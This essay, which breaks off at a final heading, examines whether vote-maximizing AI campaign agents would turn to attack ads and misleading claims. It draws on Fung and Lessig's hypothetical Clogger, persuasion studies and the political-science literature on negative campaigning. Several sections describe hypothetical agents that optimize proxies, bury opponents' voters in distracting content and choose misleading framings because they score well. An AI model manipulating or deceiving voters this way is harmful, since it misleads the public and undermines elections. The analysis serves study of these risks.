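# Will vote-maximizing AI campaign agents rediscover negative and misleading campaigning?

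## Vote-maximizing campaign agents and the terms of the question

Negative campaigning is the practice of criticizing an opponent during an election, whether or not the campaign also promotes its own candidate. As early as 64 BC, according to tradition, Quintus Tullius Cicero wrote to his brother Marcus, who was running for consul of Rome, and advised him to remind voters of his rivals' crimes and sexual scandals. Misleading campaigning is a separate practice, though the two often occur together. It leaves voters believing something untrue about either the opponent or the campaign's own candidate.

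Campaigns now use artificial intelligence to write messages, test them and choose who sees them. A vote-maximizing campaign agent would be an AI system that did all of this by itself, with its candidate's vote share or margin as its reward. The question is whether such an agent, instructed only to win votes, would start using attacks and misleading claims on its own.

### How a campaign agent works

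In Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (2023), the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined Clogger, an AI campaign agent whose only goal is its candidate's victory. Its language model writes separate messages for each voter, and reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with feedback, makes them more effective over time. Clogger also converses with each voter and adjusts to the replies. Fung and Lessig expect it to find tactics that no human campaigner would think of, such as flooding the opponent's likely voters with sports news to bury the political messages they receive. They also expect the other side to buy a similar machine, since few campaigns would go without one while their opponent used it.

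An agent like this essentially repeats one cycle. It generates messages, such as 200 drafts of a short video ad that differ in topic, wording and which candidate they talk about. Then it tests them. It might run a pretest, a randomized survey experiment that compares messages before the campaign pays to air them. It could also use simulated voters, which are language models told to react as a described person would, or show each draft to a few thousand people online and count the clicks. It keeps the drafts with the best scores and decides which voters see each ad, where and how often. Then it writes new drafts that resemble the winners and tests those.

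Attacks could spread through this process without anyone asking for them. Suppose 40 of the 200 drafts attack the opponent, and 12 of those attacks are among the 20 highest-scoring drafts. If the agent models its next 200 drafts on those 20, about 120 of them will be attacks. If only two of the top 20 were attacks, the next round would have about 20, and the agent would be moving toward a positive campaign. The result depends on the scores, which rarely measure votes. Voters cast their ballots in secret, mostly at the very end of the campaign, so the agent has to use a proxy that it can measure sooner, such as clicks, donations or survey answers. An ad can score well on a proxy without winning any votes.

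Fung and Lessig wrote that Clogger would have no regard for truth and no way of telling what is true. The second claim is out of date, since current language models can check many factual statements, but the argument doesn't depend on it. An agent that can tell a true claim from a false one still has no incentive to choose the true one unless truth affects its reward, for instance because voters or regulators punish lying.

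### Tools that people direct

Today's campaign tools automate parts of the cycle and leave the rest to staff. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* reports that Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of an ad. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes a platform used by Republican strategists that can test ads on simulated voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters with material the campaign has approved. In each case a person decides what the campaign will say, or reads the test results and acts on them.

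Higher Ground Labs, a progressive investment fund, is looking for agentic AI companies to back in the 2026 elections. Its *Agentic AI Open Call* defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that "plan and execute multi-step workflows toward specific goals within human-set parameters". The systems it wants include ones that improve with real-world outcomes, although the fund describes the field as very early. Commercial advertising may adopt such systems sooner. Verdict, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta was working to let brands automate the creation and targeting of their ads by the end of 2026. A brand would supply a product image and a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the imagery, video and text.

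The phrase "human-set parameters" is broad. A campaign could forbid its agent to state falsehoods, or even to mention the opponent, and an agent that obeyed would never run such ads, however well they scored. But Higher Ground Labs also notes that agentic systems often act faster than people can review, and that campaigns have little capacity to supervise them. An aide who approves 300 drafts in an afternoon is mostly accepting whichever drafts scored highest, so the line between a tool and an agent is blurry. Human consultants have long run a slower version of the same cycle, and as a result nearly half of the federal election ads on US television in the fall of 2024 were purely negative (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

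### Negative, contrast, uncivil and misleading

That count defines an ad's tone only by whom the ad is about. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* (2018) classifies an ad as negative if it attacks an opponent, positive if it deals solely with the candidate it favors, and contrast if it mentions both. One odd result is that an ad boasting of a candidate's opposition to President Trump counts as positive if it never mentions the candidate's actual opponent. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued for the contrast category in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Annenberg Survey* because many reporters simply called an ad that both attacked and advocated an attack ad.

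People can apply these labels fairly consistently. In *Political Advertising in 2022* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2025), coders' judgments of 1,550 ads matched 90 percent of the time on tone, but only 69 percent of the time on whether an ad dealt mainly with personal characteristics or with policy. The coders also recorded the music, the emotional appeals, the sources an ad cited and about a hundred possible issues. They did not record whether the ad's claims were true, so a count of negative ads doesn't show how many were dishonest.

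An ad's tone also doesn't determine whether it is rude. Brooks and Geer (2007), in *Beyond Negativity*, treat tone, civility and focus (issues or personal traits) as three separate dimensions of a message. They define an uncivil message as one with inflammatory wording that adds nothing to its claim. Ordinary usage doesn't separate these dimensions. Lipsitz and Geer, in *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity*, note that scholars count any criticism of an opponent as negative, while many citizens use the word only for criticism they consider unfair. The difference matters to an agent because of backlash, the support that an attacker loses when voters dislike the attack. If voters resent only the attacks they find unfair, an agent could criticize the opponent constantly with little backlash, as long as voters considered the criticism fair.

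A misleading claim is one that is false, or one that is true but chosen or framed so that voters draw a false conclusion. Take an invented race between Senator Dana Hale and a challenger, the former mayor Lee Moss. Moss's campaign could run any of these four ads:

- "Hale voted twice against repairing the river bridge." Hale did. The ad is negative and true.
- "Hale voted to cut veterans' care." Hale voted for a budget that closed one veterans' office and raised spending on veterans overall. The ad is negative and misleading.
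- "Moss opened the county's first free clinic." Moss did. The ad is positive and true.
- "Moss cut crime in half as mayor." Crime fell by 4 percent. The ad is positive and false.

Adding the word "spineless" before Hale's name would make the bridge ad uncivil but no less accurate. Adding a promise that Moss will repair the bridge would make it a contrast ad. Real campaigns also produce ads that are both negative and false, the combination most people have in mind when they worry about AI. Axios reported that Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake (an AI-made video of a real person saying something they never said) in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say he has only seen a farm on Instagram. But an agent could learn to attack without deceiving, or to make false boasts about its own candidate without attacking the opponent. Attacks and lies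 therefore need separate tests, because evidence that attacks win votes does not show that lies do.

### The arithmetic of a two-candidate race

In a race between two candidates, an attack can help the attacker in two ways. It can convert one of the opponent's voters, which moves the margin by 2, because the opponent loses a vote and the attacker gains one. Or it can keep one of the opponent's voters at home, which moves the margin by 1. Backlash works in the other direction: each supporter of the attacker who stays home in disgust moves the margin by −1, and a supporter who defects to the opponent would move it by −2. Leaving defectors aside, if *c* is the number of conversions, *a* the number of opposing voters who abstain and *b* the number of supporters who stay home, then

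change in margin = 2*c* + *a* − *b*

In this example, each candidate starts with 500 votes. The attack converts 5 of the opponent's voters, which makes the count 505 to 495. Another 10 of the opponent's voters stay home, so the opponent falls to 485. The attack also puts off 5 of the attacker's own supporters, who don't vote, so the attacker falls back to 500. The final margin is 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 votes, and the attacker has 50.8 percent of the 985 votes cast.

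The attacker won here with as many votes as before the attack, because the 5 converts replaced the 5 supporters lost to backlash. Someone looking only at the attacker's total would conclude that the attack had no effect. Small changes in the numbers can reverse the outcome. If the attack still converts 5 voters but drives away 12 supporters and none of the opponent's supporters abstain, the attacker loses by 493 to 495.

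A fall in turnout doesn't by itself help either side. If a race is tied at 500 votes each and an attack keeps 10 voters on each side at home, it has caused demobilization, a drop in turnout, but the race is still tied at 490 each. The margin moves when there is differential turnout, a change in turnout that differs between the two sides' supporters. An agent could therefore gain from discouraging voters only if it discouraged more of the other side's supporters than its own.

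One exception depends on how the campaign words the agent's goal. Suppose a candidate leads by 600 to 400 and an ad keeps 50 voters on each side at home. The margin is still 200 votes, but the leader's share rises from 60 percent to 61.1 percent (550 of 900). An agent maximizing vote share would score this ad as a success, while one maximizing the margin would score it as neutral. Fung and Lessig describe Clogger's objective as winning in one place and as vote share in another, though the two goals nearly coincide in a close race.

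### How researchers measure an effect

None of the quantities in the formula can be observed directly. A campaign that attacks and loses might have lost by more if it had stayed positive. Candidates who are behind also have more reason to attack, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would make attacks appear to cause defeats they did not cause. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. A researcher recruits, say, 2,000 people, randomly assigns each to see either the attack ad or an ad on an unrelated subject, then asks them all how they intend to vote. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from either the ad or chance differences between the groups.

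With 1,000 people in each group and an evenly split electorate, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2 percentage points between the groups in support for a candidate. The attack in the worked example decided the election but raised the attacker's share by less than 1 point, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed its effect.

Researchers also measure different outcomes, such as how people rate a candidate from 0 to 100, which candidate they choose, or what they remember. To combine such results, researchers convert them into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread around the average). If people who saw an attack rate its target at 48, the others rate the target at 50, and the standard deviation is 20 points, then *d* is −0.1. For vote choice in an even race,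 the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a shift of 1 percentage point gives a *d* of only 0.02. Effects that psychologists would call negligible can therefore matter a great deal in a close election.

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) used this scale to combine 294 findings from 111 studies. Many of the studies analyzed real campaigns, without randomly assigned groups. For those, the paper used the formula *d* = 2*t*/√*df*, in which *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and *df* is roughly the number of cases. A *t* of 2, which most researchers would accept as statistically significant, gives a *d* of 0.04 when there are 10,000 cases. The 21 findings on whether people remember negative ads better than positive ones had a larger average *d*, 0.28, although with a good deal of uncertainty. If that average is right,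 the typical person who saw a negative ad remembered it better than about 61 percent of the people who saw a positive ad remembered theirs.

### Three answers

One answer is that vote-maximizing agents will turn to attacks and misleading claims, because their reward depends only on votes and such messages win votes. Another is that they will not, because attacks on average win no more votes than other messages, and an agent that measures results accurately would learn this. A third is that it depends on the rules of the contest, because the voting system, the number of candidates and the laws on campaign speech determine how much an attack or a falsehood hurts the campaign that uses it, and how much of an attack's benefit goes to a rival who took no part in it.

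## The case that they will turn to attacks and deception

People who expect vote-maximizing agents to attack and mislead usually argue from incentives. Fung and Lessig suggested in Scientific American that political consultants might come to see using a machine like Clogger as part of their professional duty to a client. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences and warned of a "race to the bottom", in which competing AI systems become more successful but less safe. They argue that the organizations deploying such systems keep the gains, while the falsehoods typically harm the public. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which analyzed 91,000 persuasive conversations with AI models, concludes more cautiously that optimizing for persuasion may reduce truthfulness somewhat.

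Even an agent with no scruples has no reason to run an attack that loses votes. The case therefore depends on whether attacks and misleading claims tend to win votes, as well as on the agent's incentives. The argument that they do rests on a point of logic, a psychological bias, a model from game theory and the habits of campaign professionals.

### Truthfulness as a constraint

Let *A* be the set of all messages an agent could send and *T* the truthful messages in that set. Let *V*(*m*) be the change in the margin that the agent can expect from message *m*, after subtracting backlash and any other penalty. Then

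max *V*(*m*) over all *m* in *A* ≥ max *V*(*m*) over all *m* in *T*

This must be true because the best truthful message is also in *A*. Requiring honesty can lose the campaign votes or make no difference, but it can't win more votes than the best message available without the rule.

The inequality doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether there is one. In the invented race between Hale and Moss, suppose the true ad about the bridge would add 6 votes to Moss's margin and the misleading ad about veterans' care would add 9. If those are the only two ads, an agent free to mislead will run the veterans' care ad, and Moss's margin will be 3 votes larger than it would be with an agent that had to be honest. But if a local newspaper would correct that ad and cut its gain to 4 votes, the agent will run the bridge ad even though no rule requires it to tell the truth.

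The same reasoning applies to tone. An agent allowed to run both positive ads and attacks can do at least as well as one limited to either kind. The inequality shows that a wider choice never hurts, but it does not show which messages an agent would choose. It also applies to the best message that exists, which the agent may never find. If most false drafts do badly in tests, an agent that skips them might find a good true one sooner on the same testing budget.

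There is some reason to think honesty usually puts an agent at a disadvantage. The damaging facts about Hale are limited in number, but an agent could invent any number of damaging falsehoods. However, Polborn and Yi (2004) argue in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning* that candidates tend to avoid outright lies because getting caught would hurt them badly. The veterans ad carries less of that risk, since Hale really did vote for the budget that closed the office. So the case that honesty is a disadvantage is probably stronger for misleading uses of true facts than for inventions.

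### The extra weight of bad news

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad information more weight than equally strong good information. Richard Lau's *Two Explanations for Negativity Effects in Political Behavior* (1985), an early study of this bias in politics, used surveys from US presidential and congressional elections and found that voters' unfavorable impressions of candidates counted for more than their favorable ones. It found some support for two explanations. One is that people mostly expect good things of others, so a fault stands out. The other is that people care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about securing a good one.

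A much larger recent test used headlines from Upworthy, a news website that used to show randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these variations, which readers saw some 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while positive words lowered it. The effect is small, roughly one extra click for every 2,800 times the headline appeared, but an agent that used clicks as a proxy for votes would be optimizing a measure that negative words increased.

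In a two-candidate race, lowering the opponent's standing is as useful as raising one's own, so even a modest negativity bias among voters could favor attacks. Suppose a good fact about Moss raises Moss's rating by 2 points, and an equally strong bad fact about Moss's opponent, Hale, lowers Hale's by 3. The attack is the better ad as long as backlash lowers Moss's own rating by less than 1 point.

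Attacks might also work on voters who have no such bias. Polborn and Yi point out that candidates can advertise their education and experience but can't easily prove that they have never been corrupt, while their opponents have every reason to look for evidence that they have. In Polborn and Yi's model, each candidate can send voters one true message, either about a strength of their own or about a flaw in the opponent. Candidates attack when the opponent's flaw is serious or when they have little good to report about themselves. Voters understand this, so an attack also lowers their opinion of the attacker, because it suggests that the attacker had little good to report. This produces a kind of backlash even though nobody in the model dislikes negativity.

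Voters in the model are better off when candidates can attack each other. When the two kinds of information matter equally, the expected quality of the winner is 1.166 if candidates may only praise themselves, 1.200 if they may also attack, and 1.233 if voters know everything. Allowing attacks therefore closes about half the gap between self-praise alone and full information. This result applies only to true attacks, because the model excludes false ones.

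### Who attacks whom

In *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, Skaperdas and Grofman (1995) worked out how candidates would divide their effort between positive and negative campaigning when the candidate with the most votes wins. Each candidate starts with some supporters, and the remaining voters are undecided. Positive campaigning attracts undecided voters, with diminishing returns. Negative campaigning makes some of the target's supporters undecided, but it also drives away a percentage of the attacker's own supporters. The candidates choose their strategies at the same time, and each wants the largest possible lead.

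A simplified version shows why the trailing candidate attacks more. Let *S* be the number of the attacker's supporters and *O* the number of the opponent's. If a week of attacks detaches a fraction *f* of the opponent's supporters and a fraction *g* of the attacker's own, then

net gain in the margin = *fO* − *gS*

A trailing candidate has a large *O* to attack and a small *S* to lose. The leader is in the opposite position.

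Suppose there are 1,000 voters, of whom 450 support the leader, 350 support the trailing candidate and 200 are undecided. A week of attacks drives away 4 percent of the opponent's supporters and 2 percent of the attacker's own. If the trailing candidate attacks, the leader loses 18 supporters and the attacker loses 7, for a net gain of 11. If the leader attacks, the trailing candidate loses 14 and the leader loses 9, for a net gain of 5. Each candidate has four weeks. The first week of positive ads wins 12 undecided voters, the second 9, the third 7 and the fourth 4. The trailing candidate should run one positive week and three weeks of attacks, because a second positive week would gain less than an attack. The leader should run three positive weeks and one week of attacks, because only the fourth positive week would gain less than an attack.

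The trailing candidate can gain even from attacks that seem to backfire badly. If each week of attacks drove away 3 percent of both candidates' supporters, the leader would lose 13.5 voters on average and the trailing candidate 10.5, shrinking the gap by 3. Even without knowing this theory, an agent whose scores tracked the margin accurately would mostly praise a leading candidate and mostly attack on behalf of a trailing one, using the same software.

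Trailing candidates have another reason to attack, because a riskier campaign can improve their chance of winning. *Attack Politics* (Palacios-Huerta and Knight) notes that strategists consider negative ads very effective but also more likely to backfire on the sponsor. A candidate who expects to lose by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that margin, has about a 2 percent chance of winning. A riskier campaign with the same average result but a standard deviation of 4 points raises that chance to about 16 percent. An agent rewarded only for winning would choose the riskier campaign, even though its messages win no extra votes on average, while an agent rewarded for its candidate's margin would be indifferent between the two.

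*Going Negative in Comparative Perspective* (Desposato, 2008) builds both considerations into a model in which candidates maximize their chance of winning. The model is used to calculate the trailing candidate's chances in a close race.

| | Trailing candidate stays positive | Trailing candidate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays positive | 41% | 55% |
| Leader attacks | 38% | 47% |

The trailing candidate does better by attacking, whatever the leader does. Unless the leader is far ahead, the leader also does better by attacking, so both go negative. When the leader is far ahead, only the trailing candidate attacks, which raises that candidate's chance of winning from 2 to 10 percent. The leader stays positive because attacking back would make a nearly won race less certain.

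These results depend heavily on what Desposato assumed about voters. In the table, a negative message has twice the average impact of a positive one and only a mild backlash. If the two kinds of message had the same average impact, the leader would always stay positive. If voters strongly disliked attacks, both candidates would stay positive in a close race, and only a desperate candidate would attack. Skaperdas and Grofman's model is similarly limited because, as Polborn and Yi observe, it doesn't explain why voters react to campaigning as they do. Game theory can therefore show who would attack if attacks work, but it can't establish that they do.

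Skaperdas and Grofman found that in a three-candidate race, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents. If the candidates have 400, 350 and 150 supporters, an attack that detaches 4 percent of the target's supporters takes 16 voters from the leader, 14 from the runner-up or 6 from the third candidate. The leader therefore attacks the runner-up, if anyone, and the other two attack the leader, except that a third candidate who is far behind and can only play spoiler doesn't attack at all. In *Strategic Positioning and Campaigning*, Glazer (1998) compares this to a three-way duel, in which the best shot may be the least likely to survive because both opponents aim there first. The finding also implies that an extreme party could grow almost as large as a major party before anyone attacked it, which Glazer thought unrealistic.

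This pattern of targets appears in real elections. In Brazil, a candidate can sue for the right to reply to a slanderous, defamatory or false accusation. Nakaguma and Souza (2022), in *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, used these lawsuits to trace who attacked whom in 10,461 municipal races. In single-round contests between two or three serious candidates, the runner-up attacked most. In the three-candidate contests, the front-runner was the most common target. Nakaguma and Souza also compared candidates who had narrowly finished second in the previous election with those who had narrowly finished third. The runners-up were about 2 percentage points more likely to be attacked the next time, 160 percent above the rate for third-place candidates. The lawsuits miss attacks that the target chose to ignore, but they capture accusations that the target considered false or defamatory, so the evidence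 bears on dirty campaigning as well as ordinary criticism.

German candidates fit the theory less well. Maier, Stier and Oschatz (2022), in *Are candidates rational when it comes to negative campaigning?*, surveyed candidates after three state elections in 2021. Those who had expected to lose did not think attacks were more worthwhile than those who had expected to win did. Germany's several competitive parties and coalition governments may explain part of the difference, but the finding is still a reason not to assume the theory holds for all campaigns.

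### What professionals believe and buy

American consultants follow the theory more closely. Desposato reports that Theilmann and Wilhite asked political consultants whether they would run a positive or a negative campaign in a set of hypothetical races. All of them chose to go negative when behind and positive when ahead, as Skaperdas and Grofman's model predicts.

Their clients also pay for many attack ads. The Wesleyan Media Project counted every ad airing on broadcast television and national cable in the presidential, Senate and House races from September 1 to November 5, 2024.

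| Sponsor | Negative | Contrast | Positive | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates alone | 374,529 | 484,924 | 444,980 | 29% |
| Outside groups | 618,009 | 178,440 | 70,765 | 71% |
| Parties alone | 89,431 | 3,010 | 55 | 97% |
| Candidates jointly with a party or group | 165,256 | 110,980 | 64,315 | 49% |
| Private citizens | 153 | 1,375 | 743 | 7% |
| All sponsors | 1,247,378 | 778,729 | 580,858 | 48% |

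About 78 percent of the airings criticized an opponent, counting contrast ads. Candidates' own ads were far less negative than those of the parties and groups that supported them. One plausible reason is backlash, since voters can punish a candidate who attacks but can't vote against an outside group. Candidates also have to introduce themselves, which groups don't. If backlash is the reason, an agent working for an outside group would have more to gain from attacks than one working for the candidate.

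Donald Trump's presidential campaign was an extreme case of negative campaigning. In late August 2024, the Wesleyan Media Project reported that 95 percent of pro-Trump ads since Joe Biden's withdrawal had only attacked Kamala Harris. Harris's side was running a mix of contrast and promotional ads. Trump won, but we can't tell from one election whether the attacks helped.

Political strategists still admire effective attack ads. Kight (2026), in *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect*, asked operatives from both parties about the midterms, in which campaigns spent a record $11.6 billion on advertising. Republicans praised a series of ads about lawsuits that Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas had brought against patients with overdue medical bills. Operatives in both parties named an ad against Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as one of the most damaging of the year, although Ricketts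 was still expected to win. The article also describes a failed attack by Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio. His ad featured the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton, and one internal Republican poll showed Acton's lead growing by 6 points afterward.

But the professionals may be wrong about negative campaigning, and some of them think so themselves. The Cook Political Report quotes the Republican pollster David Winston, who blamed his party's losses partly on "an overreliance on outdated, negative messaging", and cites a Democratic consultant who thought early positive ads were underrated. An article in the New Pittsburgh Courier says attack ads persist because of old beliefs about what works.

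Consultants would have trouble learning from experience whether attacks work. Suppose going negative adds 1 point to the margin, and election results typically differ from expectations by 8 points for other reasons. A consultant would need to compare about 500 negative campaigns with 500 positive ones before the difference stood out clearly from chance. No one works on that many comparable races. Consultants who are wrong about attacks could therefore have long and successful careers.

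A campaign may buy attacks without believing that they work. In the German survey, 43 percent of candidates thought that the drawbacks of attacking outweighed the benefits, and only 26 percent thought the opposite. Yet Maier and colleagues found that 78 percent of the candidates who saw more drawbacks than benefits had attacked anyway. Some may have wanted to draw a contrast on policy or answer an attack, regardless of the effect on their vote.

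Researchers could test whether the professionals are right in two ways. They could ask consultants to predict which of, say, 50 ads will move the most voters, then test all 50 in randomized experiments. If the predictions did no better than chance, the consultants' confidence would be weak evidence. Researchers could also randomly assign some areas to receive attacks and others to receive positive ads, and compare the votes. Meta-analyses of existing studies find no average advantage for attacks, which is the main evidence against the professionals' view.

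The professionals' beliefs matter for an AI agent even if they are mistaken, because language models learn from text that includes decades of campaign ads and advice on how to write them. An agent's first drafts would probably contain plenty of attacks. If it optimized for a poor proxy for votes, it might keep running attacks for as long as human consultants have.

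## The case that they will not, because attacks win no extra votes

The opposing view is that attacks win no more votes than other messages, so even an agent with no ethical constraints would have no reason to prefer them. Political scientists have tested attacks for decades and found them much less effective than consultants' use of them would suggest.

### What 111 studies add up to

In the meta-analysis *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements*, Lau, Sigelman and colleagues (1999) statistically combined 123 findings from 52 studies and concluded that negative ads appeared no more effective than positive ones. They also tested eleven hypotheses about special circumstances in which negative ads might have clear effects, and rejected all eleven.

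By 2007 the research had more than doubled, and Lau and colleagues repeated the review with 294 findings from 111 studies. They asked about 275 scholars for unpublished work, because researchers often don't publish disappointing results, and a review of published studies alone would then exaggerate the effects. Every finding had to compare negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones.

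After converting each finding to an effect size (*d*), they made two corrections. One gave larger studies more weight. For example, a 1994 dissertation by David Bullock showed ads for invented candidates to 451 prospective jurors, and the attacks reduced support for their target by a very large *d* of 1.09. Arceneaux and Nickerson sent real messages to young undecided voters in Minnesota and surveyed 1,385 of them. Those attacks did very slightly worse than positive messages, with a *d* of −0.02. The simple average of the two results is 0.54, but weighting them by sample size lowers it to 0.25.

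The other correction was for unreliable measurement. Random errors in people's answers widen their spread, which makes *d* too small. The correction enlarges *d* but also makes the estimate less certain. Most of the studies hadn't reported how reliable their measures were, so Lau and colleagues had to assume a value.

In the table, a positive number for liking or votes favors the attacker, and a positive number for memory means people remembered negative ads better.

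| Outcome | Findings | Uncorrected *d* | Fully corrected *d* | Standard error of corrected *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the ad | 21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Liking for the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Liking for the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Vote intention | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
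| Actual vote choice | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Attacks seem to hurt their targets a little, but they also hurt the attacker, whose standing fell in 33 of the 40 findings on backlash. These two effects were measured largely in different studies, so the difference between them doesn't show that attackers lose more than their targets. Only ten studies compared the damage to both candidates, and their results vary too much to settle which one suffers more.

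For a vote-maximizing agent, the findings on votes matter more than those on liking, and only 12 of the 43 findings on votes favored the attacker. Five of those 12 were of notable size, but five findings of similar size favored the attacker's opponent. Lau and colleagues also looked for factors that might make attacks work, such as the attacker's party, the number of ads people saw, whether the attacker was the incumbent and whether the candidates were real. None made a consistent difference to the vote. The meta-analysis found no general fall in turnout but did find slightly lower trust in government. It did not compare true attacks with false ones, so it provides little evidence on whether lies win votes.

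The average effect in the meta-analysis is near zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out gains that would matter in a close race. In an even race, the 95 percent confidence interval for vote intention runs roughly from a loss of 9 percentage points of the vote to a gain of 7, and the one for actual votes from a loss of 5 to a gain of 1. Even the narrower interval includes the 0.8 points that the attacker gained in the earlier worked example. The meta-analysis is still good evidence that attacks don't usually produce big gains.

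### Fifty-nine experiments in one campaign

The studies in the meta-analysis differ in their candidates, ads, participants and questions. Some are also weak. In one, the researchers judged for themselves whether negative ads had "worked" in 25 Senate races by comparing the results with earlier projections. Pooling such studies with careful experiments could hide a real effect.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), avoided this problem by repeating nearly the same experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either a car insurance ad or one, sometimes two, current campaign ads. Afterward, everyone rated the candidates and said how they would vote.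 The project tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

On average, an ad shifted people's ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the sponsor wanted. It shifted vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could easily be zero. Attacks and promotional ads had about the same effect on how people rated the candidates, and Coppock and colleagues concluded that tone doesn't matter much.

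Their result for votes supports that conclusion less well. Attack ads shifted vote intention by 2.8 points more than promotional ads did, with a standard error of 1.6 and a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.3 to 5.9 points. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is four times as large as the average effect of an ad. An agent choosing between two ads can act on its best guess without being 95 percent sure, and on this evidence alone the best guess would be the attack ad.

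However, the experiments measured support for the candidate an ad was about, which for an attack means the target. An ad attacking Donald Trump did well if fewer people intended to vote for him. It got the same credit whether a Trump voter switched to Hillary Clinton, chose a third party or decided to stay home, although a switch to Clinton changes the margin between them twice as much. A Clinton supporter who disliked the ad so much that she decided not to vote wouldn't have affected its score. So the 2.8-point advantage may overstate what attacks were worth to the campaigns that paid for them.

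The experiments also tested the effect of one extra ad in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired, mostly about two very well-known people. In a mayoral race, voters who have never heard of either candidate might react more strongly to either an attack or a positive ad.

### Newer evidence on backlash

Reviewers still rely on the 2007 meta-analysis. The Polarization Research Lab, which studies political division in the United States, says later work generally confirms that negative campaigning is ineffective. It advises candidates to spend their money on canvassing and name recognition.

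A British experiment gives some idea of how backlash works. In *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,664 people leaflets from two invented candidates for Parliament, one Labour and one Conservative. The challenger's leaflet always praised the challenger, and in some versions it also criticized the incumbent's policies, personal background or both. The personal attacks were mild, such as criticizing the incumbent for having gone to Oxford or being a career politician.

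Even so, people liked the challenger less after reading a personal attack. They did not like the incumbent any less, and may have liked the incumbent more. The challenger's drop was mainly among people who backed neither party, whom a campaign would most want to persuade. Criticism of policy did not change people's opinion of either candidate. In a follow-up survey of 300 people, respondents thought less of politicians who had gone to Oxford or had spent their careers in politics, so the attacks were aimed at real weaknesses. But many thought it uncivil or irrelevant for an opponent to bring them up. The experiment measured liking rather than votes, and American voters may tolerate more.

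*Hostile Campaign Rhetoric and Electoral Outcomes* (2026) also found that more hostile candidates received fewer votes, in US elections for governor between 2010 and 2023. It used three language models to rate candidates' incivility and character attacks. An increase of one standard deviation in hostility was associated with a vote share 2.5 to 3 points lower. But the models' training data may have included the election results, which could have biased them toward rating losing campaigns as more hostile.

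Other studies find that attacks help. *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* (Gordon, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections and found that negative ads shifted the candidates' relative vote shares more than positive ads did. *Going Negative Online?* (2019) reports on a study of Senate elections by Wang, Lewis and Schweidel, which used differences in advertising along the borders between television markets. The study found that candidates' own negative ads raised their vote share, and that ads from political action committees were significantly less effective. This is some evidence against the idea that outside groups gain more from attacks because voters can't punish them.

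Motte (2025), in *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, found that even insults can temporarily raise a politician's support. He scored 3 million posts by members of Congress for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and linked them to a large survey of voters. In the week after a representative's most toxic days, the share of people in the district who intended to vote for that representative rose by 2.4 points, then fell back. The gain came mostly from voters who already leaned toward the representative, while strong opponents became less supportive. Milder episodes had no visible effect, and representatives who were often toxic gained less.

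These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence of backlash, because a candidate could gain from a rare outburst and still lose from months of hostility. But an agent that learned how briefly the effect lasts might save its insults for the last few days before the vote.

### Why campaigns might attack anyway

If attacks don't help on average, campaigns must have some other reason for buying so many. Lau and colleagues suggest it is partly because people remember attack ads better than positive ones, so they overestimate how common attacks are, and tend to remember the ones that seemed to succeed. The usual example is George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, famous for its attacks on Michael Dukakis, but John Geer found that Bush had already made up a 10-point deficit before the attacks began and that Dukakis attacked just as often.

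Failed attack ads get less attention than successful ones. The consultants behind the Swift Boat ads, which attacked John Kerry's war record in 2004, also produced an ad for the 2005 New Jersey governor's race in which the Democratic candidate's ex-wife criticized him. The ad backfired, and the Democrat won easily.

Lau and colleagues observe that most candidates have one or two general positive themes but try many different attacks aimed at smaller groups of voters. Consultants therefore spend most of their time on the attacks, even when most of the money goes to positive ads, and they may also give the attacks too much credit when their candidate wins. Social media is another incentive. In Motte's data, toxic posts got about 17 percent more likes than other posts, and he estimates that the extra likes were worth 57 cents more in small donations per post.

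People who find this evidence convincing would expect an agent that measured votes accurately to run fewer attacks than the consultants it replaces. Consultants may attack partly because they misjudge what works, and the agent would make fewer of those mistakes. It wouldn't overrate attacks because of a famous ad from 1988, or because it had spent a week writing one. It could also write a hundred positive ads as easily as a hundred attacks.

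### Campaigns that attack because they are losing

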